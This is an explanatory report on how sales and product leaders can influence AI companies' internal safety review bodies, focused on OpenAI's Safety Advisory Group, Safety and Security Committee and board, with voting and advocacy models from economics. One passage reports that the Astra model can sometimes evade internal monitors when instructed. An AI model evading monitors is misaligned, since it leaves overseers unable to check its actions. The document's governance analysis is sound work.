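# Commercial leaders on internal AI safety review bodies

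## What internal safety review is and where commercial leaders enter it

An internal safety review body is a committee or group inside a company that assesses the risks of a model or product and advises or decides on its release. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, describe these bodies mainly in frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. In the European Union, a developer can use its framework to help show that it complies with the AI Act. The company still decides whether a model is safe enough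 to release.

The company that reviews a release for safety also needs the income the release will bring. People responsible for sales or launches may sit among the reviewers, outrank them or set their pay. Any of these arrangements creates a conflict of interest, meaning that someone's duty to judge fairly competes with a personal or departmental gain. Even an honest product chief with a launch target has a conflict of interest, because the term describes the person's position.

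### From finished training to release

Suppose a company has just finished training a language model and plans to sell access to it in six weeks. The steps below follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which names a document or a responsible group for most stages. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to rate a new model. There is little public evidence on how companies pay the participants, so what each of them stands to gain is inferred from the job.

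Evaluation researchers first run automated tests for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research by AI. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate a possible problem. If doubt remains, slower studies can follow, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to get harmful help from the model. A "High" rating means that the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" rating means that the model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The testers' managers presumably want accurate results, but they also want them on time, and a two-month laboratory trial does not fit a six-week schedule.

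If the model rates High for biology, the testers' results go into a Capabilities Report. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. Much of that evidence has to come from the engineers and product teams who build the protections, and their employer rewards them for shipping a working product.

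Both reports then go to a committee. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". Safety leaders have a professional stake in preventing harm, but if they hold shares in the company, they also gain from a successful launch.

The committee can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI adds that the group will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The reviewers can therefore properly consider the disruption a delay would cause, even when nobody from sales or product is present. In the imagined case, they recommend delaying the launch by a month to test a filter against biological misuse.

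OpenAI's leadership is now the final decision-maker, meaning the person or body that can approve a release whatever the reviewers recommend. It can approve or reject the SAG's recommendations, and it can also act without the group's participation, so the SAG cannot "filibuster" a release. A chief executive is responsible for growth and fundraising as well as safety.

The board of directors comes last. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the leadership's decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Directors have a duty to the organisation as a whole and no launch target of their own. But Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. If the executives describe the missing filter test as a formality, the board may never learn that the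 reviewers wanted a month for it.

### Sales leaders and product leaders

A commercial function, such as sales, marketing or product management, is a part of the company whose success management measures in revenue, growth or launches. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because research chiefs also want their models released and a chief executive oversees every function. But the definition identifies the people whose ordinary work benefits when a release goes ahead.

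Sales leaders are easy to leave off a safety review committee. A head of sales knows what customers will pay and what a rival has just announced, but neither fact bears on whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The committee loses little that it needs to judge risk, and it can still ask sales for particular facts, such as which customers have requested a version with fewer restrictions.

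Product leaders are harder to place, because much of what protects the public is part of the product. The safeguards OpenAI lists include refusals that withstand manipulation, monitoring that catches malicious users before they do too much harm, and access limited to people the company has reason to trust. The person who decides when an account loses access and how many false alarms the monitoring staff can handle often works in product. Product managers also know how people actually use the system. They might know, for instance, that a filter blocks hospital laboratories several times a day and that the laboratories have found a way round it.

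A committee without that knowledge could approve a safeguard that works only in the test environment. But a product leader with a vote has two conflicts of interest. Like a sales leader, they have targets that the launch counts towards, and they would also be judging their own work on the safeguards. The usual compromise is to have product staff give evidence and answer questions while others decide, though this doesn't help when a product leader outranks the people asking the questions.

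### Four routes of influence

Commercial interests can reach a safety decision by four routes, and the imagined release can illustrate all of them.

1. A seat on the body: the head of product sits on the committee and votes that the existing filter is good enough.
2. The final decision: the committee recommends a month's delay, and a chief executive who has promised investors a spring launch overrules it.
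3. Control over reviewers' jobs and pay: the safety lead who drafted the recommendation reports to the product chief, who will set the lead's bonus in three months.
4. Control of the launch date: marketing announces the date before testing begins, and the testers drop the laboratory trial because it cannot finish in time.

The fourth is the hardest to see from outside because nobody overrules the reviewers, who reach an honest conclusion from the evidence they had time to gather. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper in favour of outside audits, describes this as a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams face internal pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off too early to meet deployment timelines.

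Taking every commercial member off the committee removes only one source of commercial influence. The chief executive can still overrule the committee, the product chief can still write the reviewers' appraisals, and marketing can still set the release date. A list of members is therefore weak evidence of how much commercial influence a committee is under. A product leader's seat may also add little influence if the committee only advises and the leader already talks to the chief executive every morning.

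How much each route matters depends on the body's power. An advisory body, such as the SAG, makes recommendations for someone else to decide on, so the second route is open by design. Seats on a deciding body are far more valuable because its members make the decision themselves. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or the risk management committee makes the final decision. An overseeing body, such as OpenAI's SSC, reviews decisions that others have made and may reverse them. It is the furthest from both the commercial functions and the evidence.

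Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more on defined procedures for deciding whether a model goes ahead. But seven scored 10% or less on functions that can challenge management's decisions. OpenAI's 50% was among the highest scores on that criterion, and it was not higher partly because OpenAI's leadership can bypass the SAG. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company's behavior may be better or worse.

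### The three lines model

Other industries have a standard model for separating those who take risks from those who check them, called the three lines model. Business units own risks, a separate function checks them, and internal audit checks both. The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett reports that in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

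Schuett's article applies the model to AI companies. The first line is the managers who develop products or lead research projects, up to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. They build the system and manage its risks. The second line is the risk management, legal and compliance staff, who supply expertise and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and has no part in running the business.

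Commercial functions belong in the first line, so they have a duty towards safety as well as an interest in the launch, and a head of product cannot dismiss risk as another department's problem. On the imagined committee, however, the head of product would do both first-line work, by building the filter, and second-line work, by judging it. The model's standard text, a 2020 position paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), permits this because it lets companies blend the first two lines or keep them apart. It requires independence from management only for internal audit. The IIA replaced the paper in July 2026, but the new statement keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

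AI companies do not fit this scheme exactly. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, a Responsible Scaling Officer both approved relevant training and deployment decisions and oversaw how the company carried out its policy. The researchers could not tell whether that officer belonged to the first line or the second. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for the third line, internal audit of AI risk.

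### Independence on paper and in practice

Reviewers are independent if people who gain from a particular answer do not sit on the review body, manage the reviewers, set their pay or control the information they receive. An outsider can check membership and reporting lines in a charter or organisation chart. Pay and information are harder to observe, and a body can look independent in those documents while depending on the commercial side for both.

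A company can have its chief risk officer report directly to the board, and the law requires such reporting lines at some regulated financial institutions. But the IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". They support management's decisions and are part of them. By that standard, safety committees made up of employees can vary in how independent they are, but none can be fully independent.

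Schuett collects objections from critics of the model, who argue that second-line staff can lose their independence in practice. These staff work close to profit-seeking colleagues and can adopt their attitude to risk. They often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. That last objection applies directly to the Safeguards Report, where reviewers may learn about a filter from the team that built it. Even a committee that has no commercial members and reports directly to the board could approve the filter based on a test its builders selected.

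Internal audit is a partial remedy, since auditors can investigate for themselves. But senior management can capture the auditors too, as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) acknowledges. More distance also has a drawback, because reviewers who never speak to the product team will miss things the team could have told them. The IIA says that independence does not imply isolation.

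Researchers have largely not tested whether any of these structures makes decisions safer. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although companies had used it for about two decades. There was some evidence for internal audit on its own. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, though this finding concerns only perceptions. Schuett suggests that better evidence is scarce because researchers cannot run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves and because every company implements the model differently.

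Both obstacles are worse for AI, where there are few companies and their committees meet in private. A limited search found no study that compares AI review bodies with and without commercial members. The evidence on commercial influence is therefore indirect, and comes from company documents and disputes, experiments on how a personal stake affects judgement, and medicine, banking and aerospace, which have longer records of decisions and their outcomes. Schuett doubts how far findings from other industries apply to AI companies, because they are unusually centred on research and their products create a broader range of risks. A finding from a bank is most useful when it shows how commercial pressure influenced decisions, because an AI company can then check whether the same could happen in its own organisation.

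## Who sits on the review bodies, according to company documents

Company documents can show which formal powers a review body has and, less often, who its members are. OpenAI has published a series of these documents. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) created the SAG and a team to study catastrophic risks. Before that, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body with Microsoft, had reviewed GPT-4, which OpenAI described as the first release eligible for the board's review.

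The table below covers only OpenAI, and its arrangements cannot be assumed to apply to other companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Amazon and the smaller developer G42 have their own frameworks. Where one officer does the reviewing, like the Responsible Scaling Officer in the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the officer's other responsibilities matter more than membership.

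| Document | Reviewing body | Published membership | Final decision-maker | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | SSC, as an advisory committee | Four directors, including the chief executive, and five technical leaders, all by name | Full board, on the SSC's recommendations | Full board |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | Not specified | Four SSC members, by name | Not specified | SSC and full board, with authority to delay a release |
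| OpenAI, April 2025 | SAG | "Leaders" from several functions, with no names or job titles | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | SSC reviews decisions; the board can reverse them |
| California Attorney General, October 2025 | Not specified | SSC chair, by name | Not specified, but the SSC has an "effective approval right" | SSC, with authority to halt a release |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | SAG | No names or job titles | Refers readers to the April 2025 framework | Board of the Irish subsidiary for EU purposes |

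OpenAI names SSC members in these documents but no one on the SAG, which examines the evidence first. It neither lists sales, marketing or product leaders as SAG members nor bars them from joining.

### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI published three descriptions of the SAG between February and April 2025. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) called it "a cross-functional body". On April 15, OpenAI called it a "cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders" in the Preparedness Framework and called its members "internal safety leaders" in the accompanying announcement. A head of product easily fits the framework's description but fits the announcement's only if OpenAI counts that person as a safety leader. "Cross-functional" means only that the members come from several parts of the company, so it doesn't show whether they include commercial leaders.

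According to the framework's change log, the SAG works "in partnership with safety leaders in the company", a small hint that the group does not consist entirely of those leaders. The wording does not identify any member and is not evidence that a commercial leader has ever held a seat.

OpenAI's leadership chooses the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but it also means that the leadership can let a troublesome reviewer's term end without dismissing them or giving a reason.

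The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI does not describe a vote. A commercial leader could therefore join the discussion as an ordinary member but could make the final decision only as chair. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, with the leadership again making the appointment. The framework does not specify which departments the chair or members may come from, or require members to stand aside when the group considers their own product.

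The framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person rules on the SAG's advice, decides whether any remaining risk is acceptable, and provides the resources for the safety work. The definition does not restrict who can be designated, so a chief executive could hand a release decision to the head of product, although there is no public sign that this has happened.

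The SAG makes some decisions itself, early in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could contribute to severe harm. It can ask for an outside expert's opinion. It also decides whether the framework covers a release when that is unclear. Suppose a product team wants to let customers fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it further on their own data. OpenAI lists this among the changes that can make an earlier safety report inapplicable. If the SAG decides that the old report still applies, the team doesn't need a new one. A commercial member could have more effect on that decision than on a later argument about test scores, because the later argument never happens if the product falls outside the framework.

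When the SAG judges OpenAI's safeguards, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the adjustment, and stays more protective than the rival. Sales staff are likely to hear of a rival's launch early, and they have an interest in how the company responds. The launch can properly affect which safeguards OpenAI's model needs, though it doesn't change what the model can do.

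OpenAI promises to keep a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but the SAG's recommendation is not on the list of things it will disclose. The public therefore probably could not find out that the leadership had rejected the group's advice, although an employee could.

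### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

The newer document gives much less detail about who decides. A model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the sentence does not identify who approves it. OpenAI records a justification for accepting the risk, informed by recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions. Under that appendix, the chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision. OpenAI has still not published the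 SAG's membership.

The closest thing to a list of offices is OpenAI's list of who may propose changes to the document: the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, and "executive leadership". No sales or product post appears, but "executive leadership" could include one. The list does not show that these people sit on the SAG or judge releases. The legal department runs the process for changing the document, and material changes go to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU.

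Even a named office gives limited information about its staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI has two frameworks with different legal standing, so people could disagree about which promises bind the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks the newer framework, but that framework omits the SAG's responsibility for approving threat models, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and judging whether safeguards are sufficient. It also drops the instruction to stop development when a model reaches a Critical level,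 and it applies mainly to models released outside the company.

OpenAI (2026) already addressed part of this by calling the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The newer framework also covers the SAG's procedures to some extent by referring to Appendix B. But OpenAI offers the appendix as "additional detail", and it is unclear whether ignoring it would breach the newer framework. If not, California could not penalise OpenAI under that framework for releasing a model without consulting the SAG.

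The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. OpenAI wrote it before the 2025 restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that the text does not reflect the company's current split into a nonprofit and a for-profit corporation. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level. It announced a rewrite in August 2026, after its Astra model neared that level for cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, with a Critical rating.

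### From an advisory committee to an overseer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an original member of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five employees also sat on it, the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days, so Altman was helping to judge processes for which he was responsible, alongside people who worked for him.

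This first committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined next. OpenAI still listed Altman as a member when it announced Kolter's appointment.

At the end of its review, the committee recommended independent governance, and OpenAI adopted the proposal. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, lists Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members, but does not list Altman, Taylor or the five employees. According to Fortune (2024), the new committee went from making recommendations to being able to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

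OpenAI's own wording was slightly weaker. It said the SSC would oversee launches and could delay them "along with the full board", which leaves open whether the committee's four members could delay a launch against the board's wishes. Altman remained on the board after leaving the committee.

The change also gave the committee less direct access to the evidence. In May the heads of preparedness and safety systems were members and could raise concerns at meetings. From September, the company's leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams, which gives it a way to check the leadership's account. OpenAI did not say whether staff could ask for a meeting or speak to the committee without executives present.

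An independent director can have outside commercial interests. D'Angelo is the chief executive of Quora. In its announcement, OpenAI gave his position but did not discuss whether Quora does business with OpenAI. For the September 2024 SSC, independence meant in practice that no member was an OpenAI employee.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that seeks profit but has a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, although it holds only about 26% of OpenAI's value. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put that share at $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

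The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over OpenAI's recapitalization because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for commitments, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes in the most detail.

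The most important commitment is that, on safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". For example, directors deciding whether a biological filter needs another month of testing may not count the lost sales as a reason against the delay. This is stricter than the standard for the SAG, which tries to make its requests as undisruptive as possible.

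This duty is the strictest rule against commercial considerations, but it has two limits. First, a director could argue that income from the release would pay for work that serves the mission, and neither agreement expressly rules that argument out. Second, the duty covers the people who oversee a release decision more clearly than the people who make it. It applies to the PBC's directors and to members of the SSC acting as such. The California agreement does not mention the SAG, or a chief executive deciding on a release under Appendix B. Altman has the duty as a director of the PBC, but a person he designated to make the decision might not be a director.

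Under the second major commitment, the SSC, a committee of the nonprofit, can require protective measures, including a halt to a release. It can do this even where the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow the release. The framework, written six months earlier, mentions only the board's power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

California's agreement also requires a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This right is potentially much stronger than a power to halt, because the company must get the committee's approval before acting. Under a power to halt, a release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, which it cannot do if it doesn't know about the release. The agreement describes the right as "consistent with current practice" but does not explain the practice, and Not For Private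 Gain reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the contract's terms.

The scope of the approval right and the mission-only duty is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue. A new model with dangerous biological knowledge surely qualifies. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which is both a commercial deal and a safety question. If the company can classify such a deal as ordinary business, neither the right nor the duty applies to it.

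Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models. To use its authority well, the committee needs staff and information. The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable support free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit may still have such staff, but without them the committee would have fewer ways to check what executives tell it.

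### Two boards with almost the same members

The nonprofit's board oversees the PBC's board, and for most of the year after the restructuring the two had nearly the same members. Kolter, the SSC's chair, was the only nonprofit director who wasn't also on the PBC's board, so the others were in effect supervising themselves. The agreements keep the SSC's chair off the PBC's board but let him attend all its meetings and receive the information its directors receive.

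Directors who sit on both boards already know the business and do not have to wait for a briefing. But they also have a duty to the PBC, whose stockholders gain from growth. On paper, the mission-only rule removes that conflict from safety decisions, but the directors still remember the financial information they see as PBC board members. California's agreement requires them to receive annual training on their duties to each board from the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

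The agreements also required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who would serve only on its board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the SSC and attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer. Delaware asked for two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board, and Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy that. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", and it is unclear whether "current" includes someone appointed eleven months later.

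By contrast, in July 2026 OpenAI had added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain argues that the appointments may create conflicts of interest because both men's companies are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

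A customer's interest is less predictable than a sales chief's. A bank that builds services on OpenAI's models wants new versions promptly and on good terms, but it could also lose a great deal if a model is unreliable or insecure, so its head might press for caution. There is still a conflict of interest, because a director's duty is to the public described in the mission, and the bank's customers and shareholders are a small part of that public. There is no public evidence that either man has influenced a release decision.

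California requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The PBC's board itself decides whether a director meets the second condition. Most directors meet the first, since Altman is the only executive on the board. Not For Private Gain contends that a majority nonetheless have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector that could affect their judgement. OpenAI has not published the standard its board applies, so outsiders cannot check whether the board dismissed customer relationships with OpenAI as a concern or never considered them.

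### What the documents leave out

A complete list of SAG members would not include a product leader who attends a meeting only to give evidence, and OpenAI publishes no attendance records or minutes. It also does not publish which members objected to a recommendation. Because the chair can settle a disagreement alone, the leadership may receive the same advice whether the group was divided or unanimous.

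Astra was the first model released under a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points about the model, and acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers instruct it to. The overview does not mention the SAG, the SSC or the person who approved the release, but it summarizes technical findings, so the omission is not evidence that anyone skipped a step.

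When he joined the SSC, Christiano (2026) similarly wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. Because leadership can act without the SAG, a reader of the overview cannot tell whether the group recommended releasing Astra, asked for another month of tests, or met at all.

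## What theory predicts when commercial leaders join the reviewers

OpenAI has not published who sits on the SAG, so outsiders cannot compare its advice with and without a commercial leader among its members. But economists have studied the general problem in models of firms, banks and courts. Their predictions depend on assumptions about what people want and know, and some of those assumptions fit an AI company's committee badly.

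### A vote on a release

Suppose a release brings a benefit B and, with probability p, causes a loss L. The expected loss is p × L, so the release is worthwhile when p is below B/L. With B = 10 and L = 1,000, in arbitrary units, the threshold is 1%. A member who counts the whole loss votes for release only when the risk is below 1%.

A member from a commercial function gains from the launch, while most of the loss would fall on other people. If this member counts only a tenth of the loss, the highest risk they will accept is 10%, compared with 1% for the other members. They may be honest and agree with everyone else about the evidence, but when the risk is between 1% and 10%, they will vote for a release that the others oppose.

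If the testers put the risk at 4% and all five committee members accept that figure, those who count the whole loss calculate an expected loss of 40 against a benefit of 10, while the commercial members calculate an expected loss of 4.

| Rule | Two commercial members of five | Three commercial members of five |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | No release (3–2) | Release (3–2) |
| Release needs all five votes | No release | No release |
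| Delay needs all five votes | Release | Release |
| Committee only advises | Advice against release (3–2); final decision-maker chooses | Advice for release (3–2); final decision-maker chooses |

Under majority rule, the outcome changes only when a third commercial member joins, and the change brings an expected net loss of 30. If release needs unanimity, one member who counts the whole loss can block it, even when the other four are commercial members. A single commercial member can force release if the committee must instead be unanimous to delay.

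If the committee only advises, a chief executive who already knows the risk is 4% will follow their own risk threshold however it votes. The vote matters if the chief executive uses it to estimate the risk or would find it embarrassing to overrule. At OpenAI, the chair alone can decide what the SAG advises, so the chair's threshold probably matters more than a count of the members.

Requiring unanimity can also block releases that are worth making. A safety reviewer who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a good launch might count only a tenth of the benefit, and so would block any release with a risk above 0.1%. At a risk of 0.5%, that reviewer would block a release with a net value of 5, which is the benefit of 10 minus an expected harm of 5.

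All this assumes that the members agree on p. Real committees spend much of their time arguing about it, and the head of product may know something that would settle the argument.

### What a commercial member knows and will say

The best reason to include commercial leaders is that they have useful information. Product managers know how customers use the safeguards, and sales staff may know that a large customer plans to connect the model to laboratory equipment. Evaluation researchers working with a test version might not discover either of these things.

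In the voting example, the 4% could be the average of two possibilities that the committee thinks equally likely. The risk is 0.5% if the biological filter works in customers' hands and 7.5% if customers routinely get round it. Not knowing which is true, the committee refuses the release and gains nothing. If it knew, it would release if the filter works, for a gain of 5, and refuse otherwise. The head of product's knowledge is therefore worth 2.5 on average.

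The committee first needs an honest answer from the head of product. Even if the filter doesn't work and the risk is 7.5%, the head of product expects a loss of 7.5 and a benefit of 10, so they want the release and will say that the filter works. Colleagues who understand this will ignore the statement and refuse the release as before. A commercial majority would have no use for the information, since it would approve the release either way. But if the risk without a working filter were 20%, the head of product would also want to stop the release in that case, and the committee could believe what they said.

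*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out in general how much a biased expert can credibly tell a decision-maker. A software guide with the same title (Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji, 1992) solves the paper's standard example step by step. In that example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For a safety review, it could be how wide a release the evidence supports, from none at 0 to unrestricted at 1. Only the expert knows the number. The decision-maker wants the release to match it, while the expert wants the release to be wider by a fixed amount, the bias b. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual release and their ideal. The expert can report any number without penalty, and nobody can check the report.

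Full honesty cannot last under these conditions. If the committee believed every number, an expert whose evidence supported 0.40 would say 0.45. The committee would learn to subtract 0.05 and the expert would learn to add more, so the expert can credibly give only a range.

With a bias of 0.05, the expert can send at most three distinguishable messages: the number is below 0.133, between 0.133 and 0.467, or above 0.467. The committee responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. If the number is exactly 0.133, the expert would like a release of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3, so the expert gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. This indifference at each boundary makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias. When there are only two messages, the lower range has a length of 1/2 − 2b, where b is the bias, and it shrinks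 to zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or higher, the expert gives the same advice whatever the number is, and the committee learns nothing.

Favorable statements about a model's readiness cover a wider range of cases than unfavorable ones. A head of product who says that a model is barely fit for release is therefore giving fairly exact information, whereas "It's ready for a broad launch" covers more than half of all possible cases.

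Even so, three messages reduce the committee's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016, so a mildly biased adviser is well worth hearing. Letting the expert decide would reduce it further, to 0.05², or 0.0025, because a small bias does less damage than vague advice. But this is a poor argument for letting the head of product decide, because the example treats a release that is too wide as no worse than one that is too narrow. In the voting example, the loss from a wrong release can be 1,000, compared with 10 for a wrong refusal.

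Deimen and Szalay (2017) give another reason to keep such a person as an adviser. In their model, the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns only what serves their own preference, but one who has to persuade a decision-maker may, in some problems, learn things equally useful to them both. In those problems, taking the expert's advice works better than handing them the decision.

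The prediction changes again when the committee can check the evidence. If the filter works, the head of product can bring the usage logs, so if no logs appear, the committee should suspect that customers are getting round the filter. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes earlier work by Milgrom and Roberts on people who can conceal facts but cannot falsify them. In that work, a decision-maker who understands these people's motives draws the right conclusion from their silence, while one who does not is better off hearing from several people with opposing interests.

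### Advocates on both sides

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, make the strongest theoretical case for including both sides on a review body. They argue that people assigned to opposite causes may find more evidence than one neutral investigator, because it is hard to reward a neutral investigator for the effort of looking on both sides.

Suppose a committee plans a limited release but could still widen or narrow it. A search for evidence supporting either change has a 50% chance of success. Outsiders could not judge the quality of the evidence, so the company's contract with the investigator can tie pay only to the decision. Paying the investigator when the plan stays the same would reward doing nothing, so the company pays when the plan changes.

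A neutral investigator who is paid only if the plan changes has a 50% chance of payment after searching for evidence on one side. Searching on both sides doubles the work but leaves that chance at 50%, because the plan stays the same if the investigator finds nothing (a 25% chance) or finds evidence both ways, which cancels out (another 25%). The investigator therefore stops after one search.

With two advocates, the company pays each one only if the plan moves in their direction. That happens when they find evidence and their opponent does not, which is 25% of the time, so a fee of four times the cost of a search is just enough to get both to search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, found that people who already favour one side are cheaper to hire for this than impartial ones. A head of product already has an interest in launching, and so needs little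 or no bonus to look for reasons to launch.

The argument depends on several conditions, which Beniers and colleagues set out in restating the model. The advocates' rewards must be tied to the decision, opposite findings must cancel out, and the advocates must be unable to forge or hide evidence. The decision-maker must also be someone other than the advocates, just as lawyers in court do not vote with the jury. The model therefore supports hearing from the head of product but not giving commercial leaders a vote.

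AI companies may not meet the condition about hidden evidence. Advocates in the model have nothing to hide because they look only for facts that help them. A product team comes across unhelpful facts by running the service, and can keep them to itself. The rewards may also be lopsided. If a launch earns the head of product a bonus and a justified delay earns the safety researcher nothing, the company has an advocate only for launching.

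Timing can weaken the system too. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods. Once one advocate has found something, the other can at best restore the original plan, and will stop searching if that earns nothing. The company can pay for restoring the plan, but then it will sometimes pay advocates who did no work. It is cheaper to have the advocates take turns and make the second one's reward depend on what the first one found. Most European governments prepare budgets roughly this way. The spending ministries argue for more money, and then the finance ministry looks for cuts.

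Taking turns is slower, so it produces less evidence under a fixed deadline. If the product team goes first, the safety reviewers are the ones who run out of time.

Which side has to find evidence first can depend on what the company would do without it. In a model by Rotemberg and Saloner, summarised by Beniers and colleagues, a firm leans towards extending its existing production. The sales department, which wants a new product, has to find evidence first, and the production department responds only if sales succeeds. By the same logic, the product team would have to find the first evidence for a release if the company refuses releases by default, while safety reviewers would have to find the first evidence against it if the company launches by default.

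### Paying for launches and safety

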